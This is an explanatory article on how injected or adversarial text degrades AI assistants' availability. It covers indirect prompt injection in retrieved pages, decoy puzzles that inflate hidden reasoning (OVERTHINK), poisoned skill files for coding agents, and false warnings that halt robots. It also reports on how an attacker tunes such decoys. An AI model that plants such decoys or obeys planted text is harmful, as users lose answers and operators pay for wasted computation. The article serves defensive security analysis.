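# Availability failures in AI assistants caused by adversarial or injected text

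## How an assistant produces an answer and how an attacker's text reaches it

An AI assistant is a program built around a large language model, which takes in text and generates text in reply. ChatGPT and Claude are well-known examples, and many companies run their own versions that answer questions about internal documents, deal with customer email or write code. An assistant can fail its users by responding too slowly, breaking off halfway or giving them nothing they can use. An attacker can cause such failures with text alone, sometimes with text on a web page that the user has never seen. The attacker's text often does its damage at a different stage of a request from the one where it enters, so this section follows a single request from start to finish.

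### What goes into the model

Language models work on tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. Before the model generates anything, the software around it assembles one long sequence of input tokens, and the user's question is usually a small part of it.

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) attack taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), gives a worked example. A user asks a financial assistant for the net income of a company, ACME, in the first quarter of 2020, and receives a figure. The user then asks, "What was their operating cash flow?" The input for that question starts with the system prompt, the developer's standing instructions (here, to be a helpful and concise financial assistant). The earlier question and answer follow, since without them "their" refers to nothing. The software also searches a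 document store, finds two documents about ACME's results and adds them to the input. Engineers call this last step retrieval and the whole arrangement retrieval-augmented generation.

Tool results and memory can also become part of the input. Tools are programs that the model can call, such as a web search or a database query. The model generates a request in a fixed format and stops, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the input, and the model starts again from the longer input. An agent is an assistant that repeats this loop many times on one task. Memory, which some assistants have, consists of notes that the software saves from one session and loads into later ones. If a sentence planted in a web page is saved to memory, it can reappear in conversations unrelated to that page.

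All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can handle at once, input and output combined. These windows are now very large. In September 2026 the model page for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* listed 1,050,000 tokens, which leaves plenty of room for documents written by other people.

### What comes out, and when it stops

The model produces its reply one token at a time, and each new token depends on all the tokens before it. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (Kwon, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes this process. In the basic design, it stops only when the model emits a stop token, a special marker for the end of the reply, or when the sequence reaches a maximum length.

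Most current models generate reasoning tokens before the visible answer. These tokens are intermediate text in which the model works towards an answer, and users often can't see them. According to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* guide, a request can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. They take up space in the context window, and OpenAI bills them as output. In the guide's sample usage record, 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens were reasoning, so the user saw at most 162.

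Developers can set an output limit, the maximum number of tokens that the model may generate for one request. For reasoning models, the limit covers both the reasoning and the answer. A model can therefore use the whole limit on reasoning and return no visible text, and OpenAI still charges for the tokens. The company suggests that developers new to these models reserve at least 25,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer combined.

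Safety filters are models or rules that check the assistant's input, output or both, and block what they classify as unsafe. Many are language models with special prompts or extra training for the task. A filter can also act partway through a reply, so that the user gets the beginning and then a refusal. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* documentation from September 2025 states that the customer pays for the tokens generated up to that point.

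The server reports many of these failures as successful responses. Anthropic's programming interface returns a "stop reason" with each completed response, and Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* lists seven: a natural end, the output limit, a stop phrase chosen by the developer, a tool call, a pause in a long run of tool calls (after ten rounds by default), a refusal and a full context window. A refusal by a safety classifier and a reply cut off mid-sentence at the output limit both have the same status code as a good answer, so an operator who watches only the error rate will miss them.

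### Why long replies cost time and money

Ramani and Tantawi (2026), in *An Approximate Queueing Model of LLM Inference Serving for SLO-Driven Autoscaling*, split the server's work into two phases. In the first, called prefill, the server processes the input tokens in parallel, which suits a graphics processor (GPU). In the second, called decode, it generates output tokens one by one. For every new token it has to read back a stored record of all the earlier ones, the key-value cache, and this record gets longer at each step. With n input tokens, the work in output step k is

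$$W_k = \beta + \gamma(n+k)$$

where β is the time to compute one token and γ is the time to access one token's entry in the cache. Adding up all the steps of an m-token output gives

$$W_{\text{dec}} = \beta m + \gamma m\left(n + \frac{m+1}{2}\right)$$

The last term contains m squared. For a request with 1,000 input tokens, increasing the output from 500 tokens to 5,000 makes the computing part of the work grow tenfold and the cache part about 28-fold. How much this matters overall depends on the model and the chip, but a longer reply always takes more work.

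Two delays matter to the user: the time to first token, and the gap between one token and the next. (With a reasoning model the first token may well be a hidden one, so a server can record a prompt start while the user looks at an empty screen.)

Prices follow the same pattern. In September 2026 OpenAI charged $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 and $40, the same ratio of one to five. At the GPT-6 Astra prices, the sample request with 1,186 output tokens would cost about six cents, more than five of them for reasoning. A reply that filled that model's output limit of 128,000 tokens would cost $6.40, over a hundred times as much. The price per token is the same in both cases, and according to an OpenAI help page, more reasoning effort raises the bill by raising the number of tokens. A company that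 offers an assistant to the public pays that bill, whoever wrote the text that caused it.

### Many users on one machine

A provider rarely gives one user a GPU to themselves. It groups requests from many users into a batch and advances them all together, because the model's weights (its billions of learned numbers) then have to load only once per step for everybody. Modern servers use continuous batching: after each step, finished requests leave the batch and waiting ones take their places. This is a big improvement on older systems, in which short requests had to wait for the longest one in their group. It doesn't isolate users from each other, though. In Ramani and Tantawi's model, a step with X requests in the batch takes

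$$T(X) = \alpha + X\delta$$

where α is a fixed overhead and δ is the average work that each request adds. Longer sequences push δ up, so a request that runs on for thousands of tokens slows its neighbours a little at every one of those steps. When Ramani and Tantawi compared predictions with measurements on an H100 GPU, the error was about 5 to 8% for the gap between tokens and 14 to 16% for the first token. That was under light to moderate load. The model also assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, so it understates the waiting when they come in bursts, and a hostile user is free to send them in bursts.

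Memory is the tighter constraint. *Stream2LLM* (2026) calculates that Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, needs about 4 GB of cache for a single request of 32,000 tokens. An 80 GB GPU has perhaps 64 GB free once the weights are loaded, enough for about sixteen such requests. If the cache fills up, the server has to admit fewer requests or suspend some already running. Kwon and colleagues point out that one request's growing output can use up the memory that other people's requests need.

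The server usually can't predict how long a request will run. At each step, a scheduler chooses which requests go onto the GPU. *Lightweight Scheduling Policies for Continuously Batched LLM Serving Across GPU Architectures* (2026) notes that the length of a prompt is known on arrival, but the length of the output often isn't. A request that will finish in fifty tokens can therefore look the same on arrival as one that will run to its limit.

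### Why a web page can act as an instruction

In older kinds of software, the standard defence against hostile input is to keep commands and data apart. A well-written database program sends the command and the user's entry separately (a "parameterised query"), so the database never executes the entry as a command. Programs that skipped this step were open to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into, for example, a name field.

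Language models don't separate instructions from data. The system prompt, question, documents and tool results all arrive as one stream of tokens, and the model predicts what comes next from the whole of it. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the security problems of these applications to this fact and liken it to the flaw behind SQL injection. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, thinks the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that an equivalent of the parameterised query is coming, when there may never be one. In his example, a recruiter uses a model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV that tells the model to approve it. Nothing in the system marks that line as data rather than an instruction.

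Developers label each part of the input as coming from the system, the user, a tool or the model itself, and they train models to give some labels more authority than others. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested how much these labels affect a model's internal activations. They trained simple classifiers on activations from identical passages under different labels, so that the classifiers could learn only the effect of the label. In an ordinary conversation about gardening, the classifiers gave passages written in the style of model reasoning an 85% probability of being reasoning under the correct labels, 83% with no labels, and 85% when everything was labelled as the user's. The result therefore depended on the style of the text and hardly at all on the label, which makes it hard to see labels as a security boundary. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack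 Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) similarly rates delimiters and written warnings as useful engineering practice but not as a security boundary.

Models don't obey every sentence they read, and training has made them much better at ignoring stray commands. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues, 2026), models complied with instructions found on real web pages at most 8% of the time. But an attacker who only wants to degrade the service may not need the model to obey. A planted passage can set off a safety filter even if the model would have ignored it, or give the model something long and confusing to reason about.

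### Direct and indirect injection

Injected text is an attacker's instructions or other content that reaches the model inside its input. In direct injection, the attacker is the user and types the text into the assistant. In indirect injection, a third party plants the text in something the assistant will read while handling someone else's request, such as a web page, a shared file or an email. The planted text can be invisible to people. About 70% of the 15,387 injections that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed were in parts of a page that browsers don't display, and the largest group aimed to disrupt or degrade the AI system reading them.

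The two routes harm availability for different people. Someone who types in text that makes the assistant run for an hour mainly spoils their own answer, and affects others through the shared hardware and the operator's bill. With an indirect injection, the victim is often the user who asked the question, as *Can Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks Be Detected and Removed?* (2025) also observes, and that user has done nothing unusual. The attacker needs no account and never interacts with the assistant directly.

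### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security engineers sort the harm from an attack by three properties.

Confidentiality means that information reaches only the people entitled to it. Vassilev and colleagues discuss its loss under privacy. In one of their examples, an injected prompt causes an email assistant to forward a user's messages to the attacker.

Integrity means that nobody has improperly altered a system or its outputs. An assistant that recommends a fraudulent product because it followed instructions on a web page has lost integrity, even if it responds quickly and fluently.

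Availability means that authorised users have timely and reliable use of a service. The classic attack on it floods a website with traffic until real visitors can't get through. An assistant can become unavailable less noticeably, for one user and one question at a time. People disagree about whether a quick but useless answer is a failure of availability or of integrity.

### One question, three bad outcomes

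In the earlier example, a user wants ACME's operating cash flow and the assistant retrieves two documents. Suppose one contains the right figure, and the other comes from a public website and an attacker has added a passage to it. Without that passage, the same system replies within seconds.

The first bad outcome is a late answer. The passage makes the model do a long side task before it answers the question, so the right figure arrives several minutes late, after the user has gone to look it up by hand. Vassilev and colleagues list this method among the known availability attacks and add that the injected text can be short.

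The answer may instead be cut off because the model reasons at length about the planted passage and reaches its output limit. The user then receives a partial or empty response, and the operator still pays for every token.

The user may instead get a refusal or a useless reply. A safety filter reacts to the passage and blocks the whole response, or the passage leads the model to respond as if it may not use the documents, and it politely replies that it can't help with the question. The reply is quick and grammatically complete, but it omits the cash flow figure, which is still in the second document.

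## What availability means and whether a useless answer counts

Security people would disagree about whether a quick, polite refusal from the assistant in the ACME example is a service failure or a bad answer from a working service. Which view an operator takes determines which incidents it counts and which team handles them. Much of the disagreement stems from how a few definitions are worded.

### The classical wording

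The standard definition of availability comes from the US federal information security statute, which describes it as "ensuring timely and reliable access to and use of information". NIST's *availability* glossary entry lists more than a dozen of the agency's publications that repeat it. The entry also includes several other definitions. In an international standard from 1989, availability is the property of being "accessible and usable on demand by an authorized entity". In another NIST report, it means that a requested service arrives "within an acceptable period of time". The French definition, one of several national definitions collected by the German research organisation Fraunhofer, refers to the "expected service" and the "desired time".

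These definitions all involve time, but none of them gives a number. NIST's *denial of service (DoS)* entry, which covers delaying time-critical operations as well as blocking access, says "time-critical" can mean milliseconds or hours depending on the service. The definitions also don't require an attacker. The federal standard for rating security incidents, quoted on Clayton State University's *FIPS 199* page, defines a loss of availability as a disruption of access to, or use of, information or a system, which includes a disruption caused by a power cut.

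The word "use" is difficult to apply to assistants. An archive of badly written files is still available because anyone authorized to open the files can do so. In that sense, "use" means being able to access something and work with it, whether or not it helps. But people use an assistant by asking it for something, and it's hard to say what using it would mean if the request accomplishes nothing.

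*Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines availability for computer systems in general as "readiness for correct service", where correct service means that the system does what it is for. The paper defines any period of incorrect service as an outage, so a system can be down while it is still producing output. It also separates content failures, where the information is wrong for the purpose, from timing failures, where it arrives too early or too late.

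### NIST's wording for AI systems

Vassilev and colleagues' NIST taxonomy defines an availability attack in three ways. For predictive AI, meaning systems that classify or forecast, the attack disrupts "timely and reliable access to its services". For generative AI, it disrupts "timely and consistent access to its outputs or functionality". The glossary has one definition for both, which combines "reliable" from the first with "outputs or functionality" from the second. Because the taxonomy swaps the two adjectives so easily, the choice of "consistent" can't matter much, though the word does describe what is missing when an assistant answers a question on Monday and refuses it on Tuesday.

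The change from "services" to "outputs or functionality" matters more, and it is ambiguous. A refusal is an output, so a user who receives one has, in a thin sense, had access to the system's outputs. But in the taxonomy's discussion of indirect injection, Vassilev and colleagues write that availability attacks can make a model unusable, and their example is "failure to generate helpful outputs". This suggests that an unhelpful answer can count as an availability failure. An attack can also block one capability without affecting the others.

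None of the methods they list needs to strain a server, and only one, planting the time-consuming task described in the previous section, works by adding computation. Another is to tell the model that it may not use a certain tool, such as web search. A third is to disrupt the form of the output by making the model either swap letters for look-alike characters, so that later calls to other software fail, or emit an end marker so early that the reply is empty.

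The predictive AI half of the taxonomy also counts useless output as an availability failure. Its availability attacks include poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model's parameters. A spam filter with poisoned training data can still return a verdict on every message at the usual speed, but the verdicts are unreliable.

This is good evidence for how NIST uses "availability", but it doesn't settle whether a useless answer counts as an availability failure. The guidance is voluntary, Vassilev and colleagues offer their definitions as a starting point, and the phrase "helpful outputs" is an example in brackets.

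### Whose access counts

In both of the taxonomy's main definitions, "other users or processes" lose access, so someone whose prompt keeps their own session busy for ten minutes has not carried out an availability attack unless it also affects someone else.

The restriction goes back at least to Yu and Gligor's *A Formal Specification and Verification Method* (1988), which defines denial of service as one group of authorised users making a service unavailable to another group for longer than the advertised waiting time. By their account, few security practitioners then thought of denial of service as a security problem. Slides for UC Davis' *ECS 235B, Foundations of Computer and Information Security* (2026) give nearly the same definition and state explicitly that the two groups must be disjoint.

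Indirect injection fits the 1988 definition badly for a different reason. The person who plants a paragraph on a web page may never use the assistant, so they belong to neither of the groups it describes. NIST's wording fits better because it requires only an attacker and a separate user who is harmed.

It is less clear whether direct attacks count as availability attacks. Vassilev and colleagues list misuse, privacy and integrity as the goals of someone who attacks through their own prompts, but not availability. However, their index and their diagram of attacks both put prompt injection under availability. The index alone would be weak evidence, because the publication page has carried a notice since June 2025 of an error on the page where the index begins. It seems sensible to count a direct attack when it affects other people through shared hardware or a shared quota.

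An attack is harder to classify when a user pastes in a document without knowing that it contains hidden instructions. The text arrives through the user's own prompt, but a third party wrote it and the user is the victim. Who wrote the text seems to matter more than how it arrived, so this case would belong with indirect injection.

The word "processes" also adds software to the group. An assistant's output often goes to a program, which may fail on a strange reply that a person could overlook. The look-alike characters in NIST's example would hardly bother a human reader, but they stop the next program from working.

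### The broad view

On the broad view, an assistant can be unavailable while it responds promptly. The argument runs:

1. People use an assistant to get answers, so the answers are the service.
2. A response that cannot serve the request withholds that service.
3. The attacker's text caused such a response.
4. So the attacker's text made the service unavailable to that user.

Avižienis and colleagues support the claim that an assistant's answers are its service, because they define a service as the system's behaviour as its users perceive it. But someone still has to decide what that behaviour ought to be. A payroll program has a specification, while a general assistant has at most a loose promise to be helpful, and its users know that it makes mistakes in normal use and tolerate them. Avižienis and colleagues anticipated part of this difficulty. They judge failure against what the system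 is for rather than its written specification, and they accept that failures can be "subjective and disputable". A useless answer can therefore count as a failure, but no document can settle whether it does. The claim is strongest for narrow assistants. If a company builds a tool to answer questions about its own financial filings, the tool's function is fairly clear, and it fails to perform that function when it replies that it can't discuss the filings.

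The argument depends mainly on the step from "cannot serve the request" to "withholds the service". In the ACME example, a reply without the cash flow figure clearly can't serve the request, while a reply with the right figure and a clumsy explanation can. Replies that give the figure for the wrong quarter, a range, or a link to the filing fall in between, so anyone who relies on the argument has to decide which of them can't serve the request.

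Duration also matters. Avižienis and colleagues distinguish availability from reliability, which they define as continuity of correct service, and they measure the severity of an availability failure by how long the outage lasts. A single useless reply that goes away on a second attempt is a very short outage. A planted document, however, may cause every question that retrieves it to fail for as long as it stays in the store, while questions about other companies work as usual. It seems fair to describe this harm as an outage that covers a few topics and lasts until somebody finds and removes the document. The broad view fits this case better than it fits a one-off bad reply.

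Models also refuse and ramble without injected text, so a useless reply to a request that contained such text is by itself weak evidence that the text caused the failure. Intent is a separate question. A hidden advertisement on a web page may trigger a safety filter even if its author never meant it to. This is a loss of availability under the classical definitions, but it isn't an availability attack in NIST's sense, which requires someone who seeks to disrupt access.

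Even if all three premises hold, the conclusion also depends on withholding a service being a failure of availability rather than of something else. The definitions that mention "use" or "correct service" provide that premise, but a definition that mentions only access does not.

### The narrow view

People who hold the narrow view can argue that the poor reply in the ACME exchange was a failure of quality, not availability. The system accepted the question, processed it and replied within seconds. An engineer looking for a fault would find the servers running and the queue short.

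This view also has a tradition behind it. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) describes attacks on availability as aiming to exhaust the computing resources of a language model service, including its processors, memory and limits on API use. One definition in NIST's glossary gives the examples of flooding bandwidth and consuming memory, processor cycles or power. All of these resources are finite, and an operator can see when they are running out.

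Late or missing replies are easier to detect than useless ones. Yu and Gligor observe that once a service has a stated maximum waiting time, the system can always detect denial of service, because it can start a timer when a request arrives. To judge whether a reply is useful, a person or another model has to read it, and two judges may disagree, so usefulness is a poor basis for alerting on-call staff.

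The strongest objection to the broad view is that it counts every bad answer as an outage. An assistant that fails one ordinary question in ten would have 90% availability even with no attacker, which is low even for a small web shop. "Unavailable" would then cover both a dead data centre and a vague paragraph, and an engineer who heard the word would not know where to begin. The remedies differ too, since extra servers help with a flood of requests but don't prevent refusals caused by planted text.

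### How the two sides reply

A service can respond and still be unavailable. A website that shows every visitor a page reading "please try again later" responds quickly, but nobody would call it available. That page at least admits the failure, whereas a vague paragraph from an assistant does not. Avižienis and colleagues treat signalled and unsignalled failures as two ways of failing, and the unsignalled kind is arguably worse because the user may not look elsewhere.

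Usefulness is also hard to measure, but that doesn't rule out counting a useless answer as an availability failure. Waiting time involves a similar difficulty. A timer is objective, but someone has to choose the time limit, and for a chat assistant that choice is a judgement about how long a wait users will tolerate.

Anyone who holds the broad view has to concede that an ordinary useless reply is also a very small lapse in availability, since the classical definitions don't require an attacker. That isn't absurd, because no system has to be perfect. For Avižienis and colleagues, a system fails in dependability when its failures are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. An assistant with a known rate of useless replies may be acceptable, and the security question is then how far an attacker can raise that rate.

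Useless replies and late replies need different remedies, which is a good reason to record them separately. But this doesn't show that useless replies fall outside availability, since a cut cable and a flood of traffic also need different repairs and both are availability failures.

On balance, the broad view fits the definitions better, at least when the user gets nothing usable. It is weaker at separating availability failures from answers that are merely poor, and the narrow view is a useful warning to set a high bar for counting those. Separating availability failures from integrity failures is harder.

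### The overlap with integrity

The statute's definition of integrity, which NIST repeats, is about stored information: "guarding against improper information modification or destruction". A planted refusal fits this definition awkwardly. An attacker who slips a document into a company's private store has altered the store without permission, but one who only edits their own public web page is entitled to do so and leaves every document the company owns intact.

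Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation differently for AI systems, as an attack that forces the system to misperform against its intended objectives and produce output that matches the attacker's objective. Suppose a rival wants ACME's analysts to get no help from their assistant, and plants a passage that makes it refuse. The assistant misperforms and the refusal is the output the rival wanted, so the attack violates integrity. It also violates availability, because the assistant has failed to generate a helpful output.

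The taxonomy partly allows for this. It sorts attacks by the attacker's goal, and its diagram shows availability, integrity and privacy as separate circles, but some techniques appear in more than one because they can serve different goals. Even so, some examples in different categories are similar. Telling a model not to use its search tool is listed under availability, while getting it to hide certain sources of information is listed under integrity. A user whose question only the hidden source can answer would struggle to notice the difference.

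Yu and Gligor argued in 1988 that every integrity problem causes some denial of service, because whoever needed the corrupted information no longer has it, but that some denials of service involve no integrity problem. They still treated the two as separate security concerns, partly because the formal models of integrity at the time could not handle every aspect of denial of service.

If an assistant takes a long detour and gives a correct reply ten minutes late, its integrity is intact but the user has lost timely access. A false figure delivered at once is close to the reverse, so the two properties are worth keeping separate. When an attack falls under both headings, one can classify it by its effect on the user. An empty reply or an unexplained refusal is mainly a loss of availability, because the user lacks something they needed but is no worse off than if the assistant had been switched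 off. A convincing false figure is mainly a loss of integrity, because the user now holds a false belief and would have been better off with no reply. Avižienis and colleagues also grade the two harms differently, using the length of the outage for availability and the extent of the corruption for integrity.

### A counterfactual test

Showing that injected text caused a failure, and separating such failures from ordinary bad answers, both require a comparison with what would have happened without the text. A usable answer is complete, arrives within its time limit and does what the user asked. A workable test is that injected text caused a failure if the user got no usable answer but would have got one without the text.

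The test compares how the same system handles the same request with and without the attacker's text. For a fair comparison, Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) say in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses*, a survey of attacks that slow down AI systems, that the clean run should use the same model, settings, hardware and load. They add that the tester must not choose which runs to compare by anything that the attack changes. For instance, if an attack makes replies long, comparing them with other long replies will hide its effect.

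Models are partly random, so one clean run isn't enough. Let p₀ be the share of runs that give a usable answer without the attacker's text, and p₁ the share with it. The loss is

$$L = p_0 - p_1$$

Suppose that p₀ is 0.9 and p₁ is 0.6. Out of 100 runs with the injected text, 40 fail, and about 10 would have failed anyway. If the injected text never rescues a request that would otherwise have failed, it is responsible for

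$$\frac{p_0 - p_1}{1 - p_1} = \frac{0.3}{0.4} = 75\%$$

of the failures. Nobody can say which ones, and for a single complaint from a single user the test gives only a probability.

A disruption rate under attack can be hard to interpret without the rate when there is no attack. Steinberg and Gal (2026), in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*, tested language models that control a simulated household robot and recorded how often the robot did something that failed to advance its task. With no attack, Qwen3-VL-32B did so in 9.8% to 59.8% of cases, depending on its defensive instructions, while InternVL3.5 stayed below 4%. A 60% disruption rate under attack would therefore be alarming for InternVL3.5 but might mean almost nothing for Qwen3-VL-32B.

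### Hard cases

A correct answer can arrive at many times the normal cost. *Prompt-Induced Over-Generation as Denial-of-Service* (2025) notes that attacks can drain a system's resources without affecting the accuracy of its output, and Gu and colleagues point out that a monitor which checks only accuracy may miss them. Yet Gu and colleagues don't treat a higher cost as an availability failure in itself. It depends on how much slack the system has, whether a cap cuts the extra work short, whether other users share the hardware and what happens to late results. One attack that they describe, on an object detector of the kind used in self-driving cars, shows the role of slack. A gentle version raised the processing time from 15.2 to 24.0 milliseconds and an aggressive version raised it to 41.4, and the attack's designers had adopted a limit of 30. Only the aggressive version made the detector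 late. (Both versions also made it miss objects, so timing was not the only harm.)

The same reasoning applies to ACME. If the right figure arrives after twenty seconds instead of five, and the user would have waited a minute, the user has lost nothing, though the operator has lost money. Yu and Gligor regard the cost of a service as not directly related to denial of service, which seems right until the assistant reaches its spending limit and stops answering anyone.

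A false "insufficient information" reply is the clearest case for the broad view. In jamming, an attacker plants a document that stops a retrieval-based assistant from answering a question it could otherwise answer. The reply is quick and grammatical, so it is not an availability failure on the narrow view, but it is one under the counterfactual test because the clean system would have supplied the figure. There is also some loss of integrity, because the reply misstates what the documents contain and a user who believes it may conclude that ACME never published the figure.

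The test gives the same result for a fluent wrong answer, because a wrong figure doesn't do what the user asked. The test is too broad here, because the user's main problem is a false belief, and Vassilev and colleagues classify incorrect summaries under integrity. The test can show that the attacker's text kept the user from getting a usable answer, but not which security property was violated. An incident record should list the cause and the kind of harm separately.

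An attacker who disables one tool, such as web search, causes what Avižienis and colleagues would call a partial failure, in which the system keeps working in a degraded mode. A user asking about today's news loses the service, while one who wants a paragraph translated won't notice. The test handles this well if it runs on real requests, but it would miss the damage if the tester chose only requests that don't need the tool.

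A refusal can be correct and still count as an availability failure. Steinberg and Gal played short false safety warnings to the simulated robot through its audio channel, and in long conversations the models halted in up to 98.3% of cases. They class this as an availability attack but insist that the model made no error, since its makers want it to stop for a warning. Gu and colleagues call halted action "availability-adjacent" and leave it out of their main scheme because it involves no extra computation. It counts under the test, since the robot would have carried on without the false warning. That result is sound as long as nobody takes it as blame, because the test covers whether an attacker's text caused the failure, not whether the model should have behaved differently.

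The models did not act on every false warning. Across all models and defences, a warning about an overheating motor, which could not be checked with the robot's camera, stopped the robot 10.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for a warning about a spill on the floor, which could be. None of the seven defensive prompts that Steinberg and Gal tried suppressed the false alarms while fully preserving the response to real ones.

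A correct refusal of a harmful request is not an availability failure, because the system would have refused without the attacker's text too. Avižienis and colleagues also define security as requiring availability "for authorized actions only", so a user is not entitled to a service that the operator's rules exclude.

Finally, an assistant may be slow with no attacker involved, perhaps because a new model has attracted many users. Under the classical definitions this is a loss of availability, but it isn't an availability attack. Vassilev and colleagues' taxonomy excludes flaws that cause failures outside adversarial use. The test correctly finds no attack because there is nothing to remove, but that result doesn't show that the service was working properly.

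### Where the test fails

Some problems with the test go beyond single cases. For example, an attacker's long-running request can slow everyone else's requests on the same machine. Those requests never contained the attacker's text, so the tester has to remove it from the whole system and replay everyone's traffic. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how long harmless requests take while hostile ones run beside them.

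The meaning of "without the injected text" can also be unclear. Suppose the software retrieves only two documents per question, and the attacker's document displaces the one containing the cash flow figure. If the tester deletes only the hostile passage, the document with the figure is still missing, and the system seems as though it would have failed anyway. Deleting the attacker's whole document brings back the one with the figure, and the system can answer. The better baseline is what the system would have contained had the attacker never acted, which an investigator may have to reconstruct from old copies.

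The test fails when two attackers have each planted a document that is enough on its own to cause a refusal. Removing either document leaves the refusal in place, so the test identifies neither as a cause. The tester can avoid this by removing all the hostile text at once, if they have found all of it.

The test also depends on a time limit, which assistants often lack. Yu and Gligor noted that ordinary computer systems rarely came with a stated waiting time, only a guarantee of eventual service. They also pointed out that denial of service becomes impossible as the promised wait grows without limit, because no user has then been promised the service. An operator who sets no time limit is close to that position, because an answer that takes an hour due to an attacker's text is still technically on time.

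## Slow answers: extra reasoning, endless output and overloaded servers

To delay an answer, an attacker has to find text that makes the system do far more work than usual. In 2003 Scott Crosby and Dan Wallach described algorithmic complexity attacks, which exploit programs that run quickly on typical input but very slowly on the worst input. A hash table, for example, normally finds a stored item almost at once because it scatters its items over many slots. If an attacker chooses items that all land in the same slot, the program has to search through them one at a time. In 2021 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues applied the same idea to neural networks with sponge examples, inputs chosen to raise a network's energy use and response time.

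Language models are vulnerable to slowdown attacks because the text they read influences how much they write. Attackers have made models produce longer hidden reasoning and continue visible replies after they should have stopped. They have also filled a server's memory, which slows responses to users whose requests never contained the attacker's text.

Researchers usually report the effect as a slowdown factor, the tokens or time used with the attacker's text divided by the tokens or time used without it:

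$$F = \frac{r_{\text{attack}}}{r_{\text{clean}}}$$

A factor of 1 means no effect. Several of the studies below count only tokens, and the factor for tokens can differ a lot from the factor for time.

### Puzzles hidden in retrieved text

In *OVERTHINK*, Kumar, Roh and colleagues (2025) planted decoy problems in material that an assistant retrieves. The model works through the decoy in its hidden reasoning and then answers the user's question as usual. The attacker controls a web page, document, image or code repository, but doesn't alter the user's question and needs no knowledge of the model's internals. An attacker who can't query the target can tune a decoy on a similar model and reuse it. The paper first appeared in February 2025, and its latest version adds models and coding agents from 2026.

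Let q be the user's question, z the retrieved text and R(q, z) the number of reasoning tokens the model generates. R varies from run to run, so the attacker looks for an altered text z* that maximises its average while the new answer y* stays close to the original answer y:

$$\max_{z^*}\ \mathbb{E}\left[R(q,z^*)\right]\quad\text{subject to}\quad y^*\approx y$$

The attack is hard to notice because it must leave the answer correct. Users have little reason to complain, and operators who don't watch token counts see only a bigger bill.

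Sudoku puzzles made better decoys than harder problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. Averaged over OpenAI's o1 and o1-mini and the open model DeepSeek-R1, the Sudoku puzzles took about 21,000 reasoning tokens and the Olympiad problems about 8,900. Kumar and colleagues suspect that models reason longest on tasks with many small steps that they can check, because each check may lead them to go back and correct something. For most tests they used decoys with this structure, Markov decision processes, which are textbook calculations about states and rewards. The planted text also gives the model a pretext for solving the decoy, since models sometimes ignored an unexplained puzzle or flagged it as suspicious.

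The largest test covered nine models from 2024 and 2025 and used a generic decoy that fits any page. The questions came from FreshQA, which supplies long Wikipedia articles; SQuAD, which supplies a single paragraph; and MuSR, a set of multi-step inference puzzles such as murder mysteries. The table gives average reasoning tokens for five of the models.

| Model | FreshQA, clean | FreshQA, attacked | Factor | SQuAD, clean | SQuAD, attacked | Factor |
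|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 570 | 7,150 | 13 | 160 | 7,440 | 46 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 450 | 5,820 | 13 | 160 | 6,120 | 39 |
| GPT-5 | 560 | 3,610 | 6 | 150 | 2,940 | 20 |
| Claude 3.7 | 340 | 1,710 | 5 | 140 | 2,870 | 20 |
| Mistral | 1,050 | 3,600 | 3 | 260 | 3,490 | 13 |

In both cases, o1 solved the same decoy and generated almost the same number of tokens under attack. The slowdown factor was 46 on SQuAD, compared with 13 in the other case, because SQuAD's easy questions made the clean run much shorter. A large factor can therefore reflect a strong attack or an easy question, so it should be reported with the raw token counts. On MuSR, where models already reason at some length, the factors reached 12 at most, and DeepSeek-R1 hardly slowed down.

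Tuning makes a decoy much stronger. On 50 FreshQA questions, GPT-5 used 3,600 reasoning tokens with a generic decoy and 15,500 with one that Kumar and colleagues had optimised and woven into the article. They report the larger number as 27.7 times the tokens used without a decoy, which assumes a baseline of 560. Their results table lists 640, which would make it about 24 times. The FreshQA figures of 13 and 27.7 describe different decoys on different models, so neither replaces the other.

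Accuracy mostly stayed within a few percentage points of its previous level, as scored by a language model with human corrections. But Claude 3.7 fell from 80% to 66% on the murder mysteries, and DeepSeek-R1 fell from 90% to 80% under the strongest FreshQA decoy. Some of these drops could be chance, since the samples had only 50 questions.

Newer models don't seem to resist any better. The decoy raised token use on FreshQA from about 560 to 2,180 for o3-mini and from about 560 to 3,610 for GPT-5. Claude Fable 5, from June 2026, generated 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. Lowering o1's reasoning effort from high to low reduced the tokens it generated under attack from 10,180 to 4,940, but the attack still multiplied its token count by about 14, because the clean runs got shorter too.

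### Coding agents and defences against decoys

Kumar and colleagues also planted decoys in the README files, program code and skill files that coding agents read. Skill files hold instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of job. They built 90 poisoned tasks, such as writing a blackjack game, and matched them with 90 clean ones. With a poisoned skill file, OpenCode running the open model Kimi K2.6 went from 722 reasoning tokens to 9,175, a factor of 12.7. The factor reached 4.3 for Codex with GPT-5.4 and 2.8 for Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5. (The maximum for coding agents is 17 in the abstract but 12.7 in the introduction, results and conclusion.) Every agent's program still passed all its tests.

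Counting only reasoning tokens understates the attack's effect on Claude Code. Its ordinary output rose from 2,495 tokens to 10,545 because agents sometimes wrote extra scripts to solve the decoy. Measurements of attacks on agents therefore need to include everything the agent generates.

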